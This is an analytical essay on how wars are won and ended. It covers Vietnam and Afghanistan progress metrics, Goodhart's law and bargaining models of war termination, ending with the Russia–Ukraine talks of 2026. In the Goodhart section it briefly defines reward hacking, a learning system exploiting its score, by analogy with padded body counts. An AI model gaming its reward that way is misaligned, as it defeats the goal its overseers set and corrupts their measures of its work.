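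Mismatched strategies also explain little of the rise in weak sides' share of victories. Weak sides won about 24% of matched wars and 63% of mismatched ones, and the share of mismatched wars rose by about 16 percentage points between the first period and the last. If the odds for each type of war had stayed the same, that increase would have raised the weak sides' share of victories by 0.16 × 39, or about six points, but it actually rose by 39. Matched wars must also have become harder for strong sides to win, perhaps because of stronger nationalism or better small arms, which Arreguín-Toft lists as rival explanations. His evidence linking mismatched strategies to long wars is more convincing than his explanation of the trend.

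### Who decides who won?

Each row in the list of wars needs a winner, but people who watch the same war often disagree about who won. In *Failing to Win* (2006), the political scientists Dominic Johnson and Dominic Tierney distinguish two ways of judging. Scorekeeping compares each side's gains and losses and how far it achieved its aims. Match-fixing is judgement shaped by expectations, symbolic events, and the way leaders and the media present the result. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of the book, the two often give very different answers.

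In May 1975, two weeks after the fall of Saigon, Cambodian forces seized the American merchant ship *Mayaguez* and its crew of about forty. President Gerald Ford sent marines to an island where he believed the crew was being held, but the crew was elsewhere, and the Cambodians released them during the fighting. Forty-one American servicemen died, roughly one for each crew member. Americans saw the operation as a triumph, but they saw the 1992–94 intervention in Somalia as a disaster, although it saved thousands of lives. Eighteen Americans died in its best-known battle, in Mogadishu in October 1993, fewer than half as many as in the *Mayaguez* operation.

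Expectations explain much of the contrast. After defeat in Vietnam, Americans were ready to welcome any show of resolve, and the crew came home. In Somalia, they expected a humanitarian mission and saw pictures of a crowd dragging a dead American soldier through the streets. Whether the 1975 operation succeeded also depends on its aim. If the aim was to get the crew back, it was met, though not necessarily because of the operation. If it was to show other governments that the United States would fight, the public's approval was some evidence of success. People can therefore disagree about the result even when symbols have misled no one.

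Beliefs about who is winning can also change what happens next. Judged by territory and casualties, the Communists lost the Tet Offensive. But the war depended on whether the United States would stay, and Americans' belief that they were losing made leaving more likely. Even if they were wrong about the battle, their belief helped North Vietnam get what it wanted. In chess, by contrast, a player who wrongly thinks he is losing can resign, but spectators cannot resign for him. Similarly, American claims in 2026 to have met every military objective in Iran could not force Iran to accept a settlement.

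### What would a superhuman tactician gain?

Suppose that a machine could plan and direct battles better than any general. The value of this ability depends on how much a military victory raises the chance of the political result. Let *m* be the chance of winning militarily, *a* the chance of getting the political result after a military victory, and *b* the chance of getting it without one. Then

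P(political result) = *m* × *a* + (1 − *m*) × *b*

and an increase in *m* raises this chance by that increase times (*a* − *b*). Suppose that the machine raises *m* from 0.6 to 0.9. In a war to drive an invading army out of a province, *a* might be 0.95 and *b* 0.05, so the chance of the political result rises by 27 percentage points, from 59% to 86%. In a war to make a foreign population accept a government it dislikes, *a* might be 0.3 and *b* 0.1. The same improvement then adds only six points, from 22% to 28%.

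Tactical dominance is most likely to win a war when an army can bring about the political result by itself. In the Gulf War of 1991, the coalition's central aim was to get Iraqi troops out of Kuwait, which its forces could do without Iraqis changing their minds about anything else. Tactical dominance can also lead to victory in wars of total defeat. When both sides believe their survival is at stake, Mack expects them to mobilise fully and suffer less from division at home. In the earlier example, if both sides would accept a million dead, the threshold falls from 20:1 to 1:1, and any lasting advantage in the exchange ratio is enough.

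Arreguín-Toft argues that the strong side wins matched wars partly because the two sides share "values, aims, and victory conditions". Both then understand the loss of an army or a capital in much the same way. But the loser can stop accepting those conditions. In his account, French leaders considered guerrilla warfare after Prussia's victory at Sedan in 1870, but surrendered when they faced the loss of Paris. After the British captured Bloemfontein, a Boer capital, in March 1900, the surviving Boer commanders narrowly chose to fight on as guerrillas, partly because they trusted the British to treat their families decently. The war lasted two more years, and as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died in the British camps.

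A superhuman tactician might also change *a*. If it won a war in a week, the public would have little time to lose patience, and if it lost almost no soldiers, deaths might never reach the limit in the earlier example. A great power could then stay in a hostile country for decades, and the cost would be mainly money. This is the best reason to think that better fighting would matter even in wars like Vietnam, since both Mack and Arreguín-Toft blame defeat on losses and delays that the tactician might reduce. The tactician would still have to find guerrillas who look like everyone else, which depends more on what local people will tell the army than on skill in battle.

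Somebody also has to govern occupied territory. In the north of South Vietnam, the US Marines put small units into villages to fight alongside local militia and gradually widened the area they patrolled. The method worked militarily and mostly avoided the harm that artillery did elsewhere, but Arreguín-Toft notes that it also showed villagers that their own government could not protect them. Better tactics could have secured more villages, but the South Vietnamese government would still have had to protect them after the Americans left.

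## What goes wrong when progress in a war is measured by numbers?

The large country in the earlier example could outlast the insurgents only by killing more than 20 of them for each soldier it lost. A real army has to estimate that ratio from reports, and a modest error can reverse the conclusion about who is winning. Suppose the reports give a ratio of 25, but 30% of the insurgents reported killed were civilians or never existed. The true ratio is then 17.5, so the country is losing even though its generals believe it is winning.

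A body count is a proxy metric, a countable stand-in for a goal that nobody can measure directly. War has no score, so commanders who rely on body counts are creating one, and anyone who wanted to train an AI to win wars might have to do the same.

### Counting without a front line

When a war has a front line, the line's movement is a fairly good measure of progress. *No Sure Victory* (Daddis, 2009), a history of how the US Army assessed itself in Vietnam, starts with the Allied landings in Normandy in June 1944. Commanders there could follow their progress by the number of troops ashore, the ground they held and the Germans they had killed or captured. When the advance slowed in July, they counted hedgerows. These numbers were roughly reliable because taking ground and destroying the German army both brought Germany's defeat closer.

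Even ground gained can be a misleading measure of progress. In September 1918, American officers in France congratulated themselves on eliminating a German-held bulge in the line at St Mihiel. Prisoners' statements suggested that the Germans were already withdrawing when the attack began, but the American staff gave these reports little weight and did not question its tactics.

The Americans in Vietnam had no front line to advance. Guerrillas operated close to their own villages and could return once a battalion had moved on. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, Robert McNamara and the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, gave General Westmoreland several goals for the year. He was to raise the share of the population living in secure areas, deny the Viet Cong more bases, and inflict losses as fast as the enemy could field new troops. Westmoreland thought he had to inflict those losses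 before he could meet the other goals. Tracking progress required defining "secure" and counting the dead.

### The body count

Operation Attleboro, in the autumn of 1966, shows what a casualty count could leave out. Over about ten weeks, 18 American and three South Vietnamese infantry battalions hunted a Viet Cong division north-west of Saigon, while aircraft dropped 12,000 tons of ordnance. The Americans reported inflicting 1,016 casualties, and General William DePuy, who directed much of the fighting, was very satisfied. After the first week of November, the Viet Cong refused to fight and withdrew towards their bases in Cambodia. They returned when DePuy's units left, and Daddis concludes that their political hold on the province was unbroken.

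The body count was also unreliable. Troops included possible kills, counted some bodies twice, and made estimates where the jungle kept them from looking. Some exaggerated, and others may have reached their numbers by killing civilians. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2017), a study of American strategy in Vietnam by the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin, explains that soldiers could seldom tell guerrillas from farmers, and that dead farmers could be added to the count just as easily. In 1970 the Army's general counsel examined whether the body count encouraged troops to break the rules on when they could fire. The resulting report found "a certain inescapable logic" in the accusation. The study also cites research on Colombia, which found that similar incentives there did lead to civilian deaths.

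Even if body counts had included only guerrillas and counted each one once, they could not have shown whether attrition was working. Attrition required the Viet Cong to lose more people to death and defection than they recruited, a threshold American planners called the crossover point, and body counts left out recruitment. If an operation killed 100 guerrillas but angered enough villagers to produce 120 recruits, it would still have looked like a success in an accurate count.

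Daddis argues that the army in Vietnam used many measures of success, although histories often treat the body count as the only one. Westmoreland's headquarters produced monthly "Measurement of Progress" reports on force ratios, air sorties, weapons losses, road security, population control and much else, following McNamara's advice to measure everything measurable. Daddis thinks the bigger failure was that staff officers rarely linked these figures to an objective or looked for trends in them. The army never settled whether its main task was to destroy North Vietnamese regiments or to protect villages. The body count made sense for fighting regiments in the Central Highlands but was of little use for judging whether insurgents were losing their hold on a village in the Mekong Delta.

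In a 1974 survey of generals who had served in Vietnam, 55% called the kill ratio a misleading way to estimate progress. Westmoreland's successor, Creighton Abrams, thought population security was a better measure but never revised the headquarters' metrics.

### Scoring the hamlets

The military did have a measure of population security, the Hamlet Evaluation System, which rated thousands of small rural settlements. Dell and Querubin explain that in the later version, a computer combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy. It used a Bayesian algorithm, which starts with a probability for each possible rating and revises these probabilities with each answer. An answer that is more common in secure hamlets makes a high rating more likely. The computer produced a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores for safer hamlets, and rounded it to the nearest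 whole number before printing.

Air Force planners used the printed ratings to help decide where to send each week's planned bombing missions. They also considered enemy movements, the position of American battalions and the goals of the military region. Dell and Querubin found no evidence that commanders systematically used the ratings to allocate ground or naval forces.

The rounding let Dell and Querubin estimate the effects of the bombing. Comparing all bombed hamlets with the rest would be misleading, because the Air Force tended to bomb places where the insurgency was already strong. But hamlets scoring 2.49 and 2.51 were almost identical, even though planners saw a 2 for one and a 3 for the other. Hamlets just below such a threshold were significantly more likely to be bombed than those just above it, so any later difference between the two groups probably came from the bombing.

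Suppose, to use invented figures, that bombs fall near 30% of the hamlets just below a threshold and 20% of those just above it. Later, 41% of the hamlets below the threshold have a guerrilla squad, against 38% of those above. Rounding changed the chance of bombing by 10 percentage points and the chance of a squad by 3. Dividing 3 by 10 shows that bombing raises the chance of a squad by 30 percentage points in hamlets that were bombed only because of the rounding.

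The study's actual estimates compare a hamlet that no strikes hit with one that received the average amount of bombing in the sample:

| Outcome | Change in probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Village has a Viet Cong guerrilla squad (average 38%) | +27 |
| Viet Cong political organisation is active | +25 |
| Viet Cong attack local forces, officials or civilians | +9 |
| Local government collects taxes | −25 |
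| Residents have access to a primary school | −16 |
| Residents take part in non-communist civic groups | −13 |

Two checks support the design. Hamlets on either side of a threshold were similar before they received their scores. During a pilot in 1969, when the computer calculated scores but nobody circulated them, hamlets below the thresholds fared no differently afterwards from those above. The pacification agency's staff recorded some of the outcomes and might have been more pessimistic about places that had been bombed, but opinion surveys and military records show similar patterns. The estimates apply to hamlets near a threshold, so they don't cover the bombing of supply routes or armies in open battle. Firepower is also not always counterproductive. Dell and Querubin cite Jason Lyall's finding that insurgent attacks fell substantially in Chechen villages that Russian forces had shelled.

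The ratings also made the damage worse. Bombing lowered a hamlet's security, which lowered its next quarterly score and made further bombing more likely. A planner could not have told from the lower rating that the last strike had strengthened the insurgents.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, uses the four kinds of failure that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018.

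*Regressional* Goodhart arises because a proxy rarely matches its goal perfectly. Suppose an army promotes the battalion commanders with the highest body counts. Some are good at finding the enemy, but others overcounted or happened to be where the enemy turned up. As a group, they will be less able than one would expect from their body counts.

*Extremal* Goodhart arises when the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds at extreme values. Fewer attacks on government troops usually mean a safer district, but a district with no attacks may be under complete insurgent control, with no government troops there to attack. A commander who used the quietest districts as models could therefore be copying districts the government has lost.

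In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example that long answers tend to be better because they are more informative, so selecting for length alone does not improve quality. Open schools are similarly a sign of security, since teachers stay where it is safe, but an army that builds schools in a dangerous district may only give insurgents more targets. Dell and Querubin cite a randomised experiment in Afghanistan in which the country's largest development programme improved security only in regions that were already relatively secure.

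In *adversarial* Goodhart, somebody games the measure. An officer who wants a promotion can pad the body count, and guerrillas who know that the Americans judge a province by its number of attacks can stop attacking until the Americans leave. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a learning system exploits its score in a similar way.

### How much of a good report to believe

Regressional Goodhart can be worked out exactly in a simple case. Let V be the true improvement in a district's security and X the improvement that officials report, which is V plus an error. Suppose that V and the error are independent, that both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and that the errors average zero. If the average improvement over all districts is μ, the expected true improvement in a district that reports *x* is

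E[V | X = *x*] = μ + *k*(*x* − μ), where *k* = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(error))

Var, the variance, measures how widely a quantity varies from one district to another. If true improvements and errors vary equally, *k* is one half, so half of a district's reported lead over the average is expected to be real. Suppose that security scores rose by 4 points on average and that the best district reports a rise of 24. Its report is 20 points above average, but its expected true improvement is only 10 points above average, which is a rise of 14. The district probably did do well, but a report at the top of the list is also likely to contain an error that raised its score.

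If every district's reports are equally noisy, the district with the highest report still has the highest expected improvement, and headquarters only has to discount its lead. But suppose a second district reports a rise of 18, and its officials are more careful, so their errors have a quarter of the variance of the first district's. Its *k* is 0.8, so its expected improvement is 4 + 0.8 × 14 = 15.2. That is slightly more than the first district's 14, yet a general who rewards the highest report would choose the first.

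*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest of the four kinds to handle, since the formula shows how much to discount a reported number. But the discount depends on the errors being normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, a goal plus an error, and finds that normally distributed errors produce only a very weak form of the law. If extreme errors are common enough, and more common than extreme true values, a higher number among the highest reports goes with a *worse* true value. This could well happen in war reporting, where most officers misjudge by a few bodies, but if a handful invent hundreds, their reports will fill the top of the list. The formula also assumes that errors do not respond to rewards, which is false in adversarial Goodhart.

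### Adding up numbers that mean different things

Some numbers mislead even when nobody is under pressure to improve them. In *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), Ben Connable, a RAND analyst and former Marine officer, examined how the US military assessed the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan. He argued that American counterinsurgency doctrine leaves local commanders to find local solutions, while the assessment system combines their numbers centrally. He found faults in what was counted, how accurately it was counted, and how headquarters interpreted the counts.

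A review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* extends the book's argument with a hypothetical example in which the number of roadside bombs doubles in two otherwise identical hamlets. In one, insurgents on the run are making a last effort, while in the other, new insurgents are settling in. The total is meaningless because the same increase is good news in one hamlet and bad news in the other. Better data collection would not help, because each count is already accurate.

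Connable's alternative is contextual assessment, in which people who know an area explain what its numbers mean before anyone combines them. Headquarters then uses both the explanations and the figures. According to Small Wars Journal, after Connable finished writing in mid-2011, the military published new doctrine on assessment and the international command in Afghanistan revised its process.

Using written judgements instead of numbers has drawbacks. An assessment has to inform the public as well as the generals, and a legislator can compare percentages from two years more easily than several hundred written judgements. The officers writing those judgements may also be assessing the results of their own work.

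### The district count in Afghanistan

From 2015, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, a watchdog that the US Congress created, published a military estimate of who controlled each district. The Afghan government's share fell from 72% of districts in November 2015 to 54% in October 2018, according to KUOW's *The U.S. Public Will No Longer Have a Key Data Point*.

The level of government control was open to dispute. In the summer of 2018, the military classed 226 districts as under government control or influence, 49 as under the Taliban's, and 132 as contested. Long War Journal's *Afghanistan watchdog* counted 145, 52 and 199. The two sources had similar numbers for the Taliban but used different standards for counting a district as the government's. The government held more than half of all districts by the military's standard and little more than a third by the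 other.

In November 2017 the American commander, General John Nicholson, called population control the "most telling" measure of success (Long War Journal, 2019). He aimed to have 80% of the population under government control by the end of 2019, which made the measure a target. It had also become easier to manipulate, because the command was relying more on regional commanders' informed opinions, a change it had described to SIGAR that May as an improvement. The published figures nevertheless showed no sign of inflation, and stayed roughly flat until October 2018, when the command stopped producing them.

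The command explained that the estimates were "of limited decision-making value". SIGAR's *Quarterly Report to the United States Congress* (2019) also records that the Defense Department called them partly subjective and said it was more important to focus on ending the war on favourable terms. American envoys were then negotiating with the Taliban. Although a government that wants a settlement may care less about individual districts, each side's bargaining position depends partly on the territory it holds. In late January 2019 the command had cited the lack of change in the district data as evidence of a stalemate, and had called the perception of a stalemate a necessary condition for a political settlement.

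SIGAR acknowledged that the estimates of who controlled Afghan districts were flawed and increasingly subjective, but defended them as the command's only unclassified measure that consistently tracked security. The military had already classified Afghan casualty figures and its assessments of Afghan forces' performance. John Sopko, the inspector general, complained that almost every measure of success or failure was "now classified or non-existent", according to The Hill's *US military no longer tracking who controls Afghan districts*.

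The public indicators that remained were harder to interpret. Insurgent attacks averaged 2,082 a month from November 2018 to January 2019, 19% more than in the preceding period, but in the first three months of 2019 the United Nations counted 23% fewer civilian casualties than a year earlier. Counts could also depend on who made them. For 2018 the United Nations attributed 1,015 civilian casualties to air operations by the Afghan government and its allies, while the military command counted 183. United Nations staff visited sites and hospitals and interviewed witnesses, whereas the command relied mainly on reports from its own and Afghan forces.

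### Would judgement alone do better?

Connable's critique applies to central totals, and experienced people judging without counts have done no better. American leaders had firm opinions about what bombing would do in Vietnam. Dell and Querubin quote the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, who expected it to deter guerrilla war by inflicting greater losses on those who waged it, and his successor Walt Rostow, who wanted to show the peasantry that the central government was "the wave of the future". The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that heavy bombing of the countryside would drive people into the cities, out of the insurgents' reach. All three are contradicted by the estimates, which show that insurgent activity rose, local government weakened, and few people moved away. Bundy had also told President Johnson that bombing would be worth it even if it failed, since nobody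 could then say that the administration had not done all it could, and no count could have changed that judgement.

The hamlet data contained evidence against the bombing while the war was still going on. The computer had the scores before it rounded them, and the Air Force knew where it had dropped its bombs, so in principle an analyst in 1971 could have made the comparison that Dell and Querubin made decades later. The comparison doesn't require very accurate ratings, because it is between hamlets with almost the same score. It also gives hamlet officials no reason to think their careers depend on the score. The district count in Afghanistan was cruder, but it showed the government losing ground for three years, which was a better guide to the outcome than the hope of reaching 80%.

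But by the same count, the Taliban held only about an eighth of the districts in the summer of 2018, and three years later they held nearly the whole country. Much of the Afghan government's territory had depended on foreign support, as South Vietnam's had. The hamlet ratings in South Vietnam described conditions while American help was still there, so even perfectly accurate ratings could not have shown what would happen after the Americans left.

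## How do wars end if nobody keeps the score?

The Americans and the Viet Cong never agreed on a count of who was ahead, and opponents in a war seldom do. *Settling It on the Field* (Ramsay, 2008) reports that the vast majority of wars still end by negotiation rather than by one side's military collapse. The two sides can settle without agreeing on who won, as long as each prefers the terms to more fighting. *Explaining War Termination* (Chan, 2003) describes a war as ending when both sides expect to gain more, or lose less, by stopping.

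### The bargaining range

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the observation that fighting harms both sides, so both would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of the spoils the war ends with. An explanation of war has to identify what prevented that agreement.

Suppose that countries A and B both claim a province, and let *x* be the share that A gets, from 0 to 1. If they fight, A takes everything with probability *p*, and otherwise B does. The war costs A *c*<sub>A</sub> and B *c*<sub>B</sub>, measured as fractions of the province's value. A can therefore expect *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> from fighting and should accept any larger share. B can expect 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub>, so it should let A have anything up to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Both prefer a settlement to war if

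*p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> < *x* < *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>

These settlements make up the bargaining range. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so it exists whenever war costs either side anything. If *p* is 0.6, *c*<sub>A</sub> is 0.1 and *c*<sub>B</sub> is 0.15, A will accept any share of at least 0.5 and B will concede up to 0.75.

The result rules out a common explanation of war, that each side expected to gain from it. Suppose A holds only a fifth of the province. It would gain from a war that it values at 0.5, but both sides would do better than in war if B offered A 0.6. For this, Fearon assumes that there is some true chance of victory, that leaders don't enjoy gambling with their countries (he allows that Hitler may have), and that the countries can divide what they are fighting over. He finds two convincing reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach a deal inside the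 range, private information and the commitment problem, and a weaker one, indivisible stakes.

### Private information

If B thinks A's chance of winning is 0.3 instead of 0.6, B will concede no more than 0.45. A, which knows its own strength, wants at least 0.5, so no deal satisfies both and they fight. In general, a range of acceptable deals exists only if A's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that chance by less than their combined costs of fighting. Here the estimates differ by 0.3 and the costs add up to 0.25.

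Something like this happened before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Together, the two estimates added up to far more than 100 percent. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. It offered compromises several times, but Russia saw no need to accept them.

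Japan could not simply tell Russia how strong it was. Russia would have had no reason to believe a boast, and revealing how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder. Fearon argues that ignorance alone can't cause a war between rational governments, since they could ask each other, so there must also be an incentive to lie or keep quiet.

The same incentive leads countries to hide how much they are willing to suffer. Let *p* be 0.6 and *c*<sub>A</sub> 0.1, as before, and suppose A knows only that B's cost is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.25. If A demands 0.65, B accepts in either case. If A demands 0.85, B accepts when its cost is high and fights when it is low, so A expects 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.675. A does better with the larger demand, although it brings an even chance of war. If A's cost were 0.2, it would expect only 0.625 from the larger demand and would demand 0.65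 instead.

Asking B about its costs would not help, because B would claim they were low whether or not they were, in order to face the smaller demand. In July 1914 a Russian minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. The German secretary of state had expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Berlin discounted the warning. To be believed, a government has to do something that a bluffer would find too costly, such as mobilising its army, but mobilising can itself bring on the war.

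### Learning by fighting

Battles are harder to fake than statements, so a war can supply information that diplomacy failed to. Suppose B thinks A's army is either strong, with a 0.6 chance of winning the war, or weak, with a 0.2 chance. B considers weakness three times as likely, so it puts *p* at 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.3. A then wins a battle that a strong army would win 60% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time. A strong army was three times as likely to win, which cancels B's initial odds, so B now considers strength and weakness equally likely and raises *p* to 0.4. If the costs of fighting on are the same as before, B will now concede up to 0.55, which opens a range of possible settlements from 0.5 to 0.55.

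The war could continue, because a second victory for A would raise B's estimate to 0.5 and its limit to 0.65, and A may think that worth another battle. If A had lost the first battle, B's estimate would have fallen to about 0.26, leaving the two sides further apart than at the start.

Several political scientists built models along these lines in the early 2000s. R. Harrison Wagner argued that fighting is part of the bargaining rather than what happens after bargaining fails. In a model by Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner, the countries revise their estimates after each battle until there is a deal both would accept. In *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (2003), Branislav Slantchev added that the sides also learn from offers and refusals, and found that in equilibrium these are more informative than battles. Fighting stops being useful once the sides learn nothing new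 from it, so a government can make peace without believing that it is beaten.

In Robert Powell's 2004 model, one side improves its offers as the war goes on, so enemies that find the fighting hard to bear settle early and determined ones hold out. This gives a way to test what countries learn from war. If they learn mainly about who would win, every battle adds information and the chance of peace should keep rising. If they learn mainly about resolve, less determined enemies should settle early, and the chance of peace should then fall because only determined ones are still fighting.

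Ramsay compared these predictions using a US Army database of twentieth-century battles. He split the larger wars into wars between pairs of countries, which gave him 379 battles in 35 wars, and used the number of days in battle as his measure of information. Without assuming the shape of the relationship in advance, he found that the chance that a war would end rose over the first 30 or 40 days of battle and then fell over most of the remaining range. It rose again only in the longest wars, which he put down to exhaustion. Surprising victories had no clear effect.

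The result favours the idea that countries learn about each other's resolve by fighting, and the curve has a similar shape when the Second World War or the Arab–Israeli wars are excluded. But each pair of countries stops fighting only once, so the curve depends on 35 endings, most of them in wars involving Western powers or Israel. When Ramsay allowed for differences between individual wars and decades, the effect of battle days was no longer statistically significant. The fall in the middle of the curve could also come from wars that continue for reasons other than resolve. Alex Weisiger's 2016 study, which followed battle deaths over time in interstate wars, gave the learning models more support. It found that heavier fighting made a settlement more likely and that sides that had done badly were more willing to concede.

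### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two governments can agree on who would win and still fail to make peace because of a commitment problem, in which both would like a deal but one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later.

Suppose the province yields 1 a year, and both countries value next year's yield at 90% of this year's, so that owning the province forever is worth 10. A has a 0.3 chance of winning a war this year but will have a 0.6 chance from next year on. A war would reduce B's payoff by 2. If B attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. If it waits, its expected payoff from war will fall to 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2, so A will be able to take 0.8 of the yield every year from then on. Even if A gave B this year's entire yield, B would get only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 by waiting, so it attacks.

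Both could do better than going to war. If A promised never to take more than 0.4 a year, B would get 6 and A would get 4, while A expects at most 3 from a war now. But once A was stronger, it would have reason to ask for more, and no court could stop it. B attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it never expects A to invade.

Land can create the same problem, because whoever holds a mountain pass or a line of forts is stronger in the next negotiation. In 1939 Stalin apparently thought he needed some small Finnish islands to defend Leningrad. Finland refused to cede them, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. Both governments had clearly wanted to avoid the war that followed.

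A large advantage in striking first can also leave no stable deal. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. If war costs A 0.1 and B 0.15, A would need at least 0.65 of what is in dispute to refrain from attacking, while B would concede at most 0.6. Fearon doubts that this explains many wars by itself, since even the leaders of 1914 didn't reason this way, but he thinks it makes other obstacles to a deal harder to overcome.

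Commitment problems may explain why some countries fight on after bad news. Dan Reiter's *How Wars End* (2009) compares decisions in several wars, including the Korean War and the two world wars. By the summer of 1940, Britain had good reason to think its chances had worsened, and learning models imply that it should have offered more concessions. Reiter argues that it fought on because the government did not expect Hitler to keep a settlement, so only defeating him would solve the problem.

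Fearon and Laitin (2008), in *Civil war termination*, extend the argument to fighting inside a state. Rebels who disarm in exchange for a share of power depend on a government that no longer has to share it. They argue that this makes civil wars all-or-nothing contests, which tend to end in a military victory after something changes one side's strength or willingness to bear losses. They studied 119 civil conflicts that had ended.

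Even when the stakes are indivisible, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy, governments can compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere, or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out construction contracts. In the first example, a draw that gave A the throne with a chance of 0.6 would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, against 0.5 and 0.25 from war. Powell (2006) therefore argues that an indivisible prize doesn't eliminate the bargaining range. The problem is again commitment, because the loser of the draw has nothing and could still expect to gain something by fighting. Fearon adds that when leaders treat an issue as indivisible, the cause is usually domestic politics. Nobody suggested in 1870 that two princes should take turns as king of Spain, because the public would have found it absurd.

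### Leaders who cannot afford a small defeat

The models so far treat a country as one decision-maker. Hein Goemans's *War and Punishment* (2000) separates the leader from the country and examines what happens to leaders who lose. Suppose victory is worth 1 to a country and defeat 0, its chance of victory is 0.2, and its losses from fighting on would be 0.1. It can expect only 0.1 from continuing, so it should accept a settlement worth 0.3. But if the leader will be jailed or killed for any result short of victory, he will fight on, because only victory would spare him.

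Goemans thought this applied above all to regimes that repress part of their population but cannot fully control it. Democratic leaders who lose a war usually lose only their jobs, and dictators with a firm grip can survive a modest defeat. Leaders in between face severe punishment whether they lose badly or only slightly. They may raise their aims as the war goes badly, because the public has suffered more and will demand greater gains.

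Goemans's main example is Germany in the First World War. In November 1914 the chief of the general staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, told the chancellor that Germany could not defeat Russia, France and Britain together. According to the learning models, Germany should then have lowered its demands. Goemans argues that its leaders widened them instead because they feared that a peace without gains would bring down the political order at home. In 1917 they began unrestricted submarine warfare despite the risk of bringing in the United States, which declared war that April. In the spring of 1918 they staked their remaining reserves on an offensive in France, and that November the Kaiser fled to the Netherlands.

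Fear of punishment does not explain all of Germany's aims. The chancellor's office drew up a sweeping list of demands in September 1914, when Germany still hoped to defeat France quickly. Germany imposed a harsh treaty on Russia in March 1918, after a victory. Goemans's account is most useful for the years between, when the government received gloomy military advice but still would not offer terms its western enemies might accept.

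### Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Ukraine's stated terms for ending the war have hardened and then softened since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. That spring its negotiators discussed neutrality in exchange for security guarantees. After its army recovered large areas in the autumn, the government insisted on regaining all its territory. Mykola Bielieskov, an analyst at the Ukrainian organisation Come Back Alive, wrote in September 2026 that the position had changed again in 2024 and 2025, when Ukraine came to want talks that started from the front line, without conceding land it still held, its security or its sovereignty. He attributed the change to a recognition of limits at home and abroad.

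A 20-point draft that President Volodymyr Zelensky published in December 2025 went a little further. The Vietnamese news site Soha (2026) reported that, under the draft, both armies might pull back from part of the Donbas, the eastern industrial region, and leave it as a free economic zone under international supervision. Ukrainians would first have to approve this in a referendum, after a real ceasefire of at least 60 days.

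Russia's terms have changed less. President Vladimir Putin had counted on a quick victory, but that plan had failed by April 2022, according to Fakti's summary of an article in *Foreign Affairs*. In September 2022 he nevertheless announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions, which left him less room to compromise. American-led talks resumed in Abu Dhabi in November 2026. Dixon reports in *The current approach to peace talks won't end Russia's war in 2027* that Russia still demanded all four regions, including land it had not captured, as well as Ukraine's demilitarisation and a renunciation of NATO membership. The Ukrainian news site Glavred (2026) mentions only the Donbas as a territorial demand, along with the withdrawal of NATO forces to their 1997 lines. If Russia would settle for the Donbas, it has reduced its territorial demands, but its negotiators have not said so publicly.

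Private information probably mattered more in 2022 than it does now. Putin badly misjudged Ukrainian resistance, but each side has since learned a great deal about the other from almost five years of fighting. Neither can predict foreign support, however. Glavred, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that Washington wanted a deal by early January, when the Democrats take control of Congress. Trump denied having a deadline, and Zelensky said that he would appeal to the new Congress if Trump could not persuade Putin to stop by the end of the year. Russia may hope that Washington will press Ukraine into concessions, while Ukraine may hope that Congress will strengthen its bargaining position. If both are optimistic, there may be no deal that both would accept, as in the first example.

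The commitment problem explains more of Ukraine's position. A ceasefire would let Russia rebuild its army, and the part of the Donbas that Ukraine still holds contains fortified towns that would make another invasion harder. The proposals under discussion are meant to replace that protection. *Moscow Expects New Ukraine Peace Talks by Year End* (2026), published by Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Hezbollah, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report of two options. Ukraine could give up the rest of the Donbas and join NATO, or the front could freeze where it is, with the United States and perhaps European countries bound by treaty to defend Ukraine. But Russia gives Ukraine's ties to NATO as a reason for the war, so the guarantee that would make a deal safe for Ukraine makes it less attractive to Russia.

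The distrust may be mutual. Alexander Lukashenko, the president of Belarus and an ally of Putin, told a French magazine that in late 2025 all three governments had accepted a demilitarised zone. He said an alleged drone attack on one of Putin's residences that December convinced Putin that he could trust neither Ukraine nor the West. Soha's reporting does not confirm that such an agreement existed.

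Russia's refusal to lower its terms is harder to explain. Dixon thinks Putin cannot negotiate seriously because his regime has come to depend on the war. Goemans makes a similar argument, but he holds that a ruler with firm control of his country should be able to survive a disappointing peace, so his theory applies only if Putin's control is weaker than it looks. Putin may also expect time to favour him. One European official told the *Financial Times* that the Americans were in a hurry and Putin was not, and Clausewitz thought that terms favour the less eager side. The annexations add something close to an indivisible stake, since Russian law now treats the four regions as Russian territory, although Putin created that obstacle himself.

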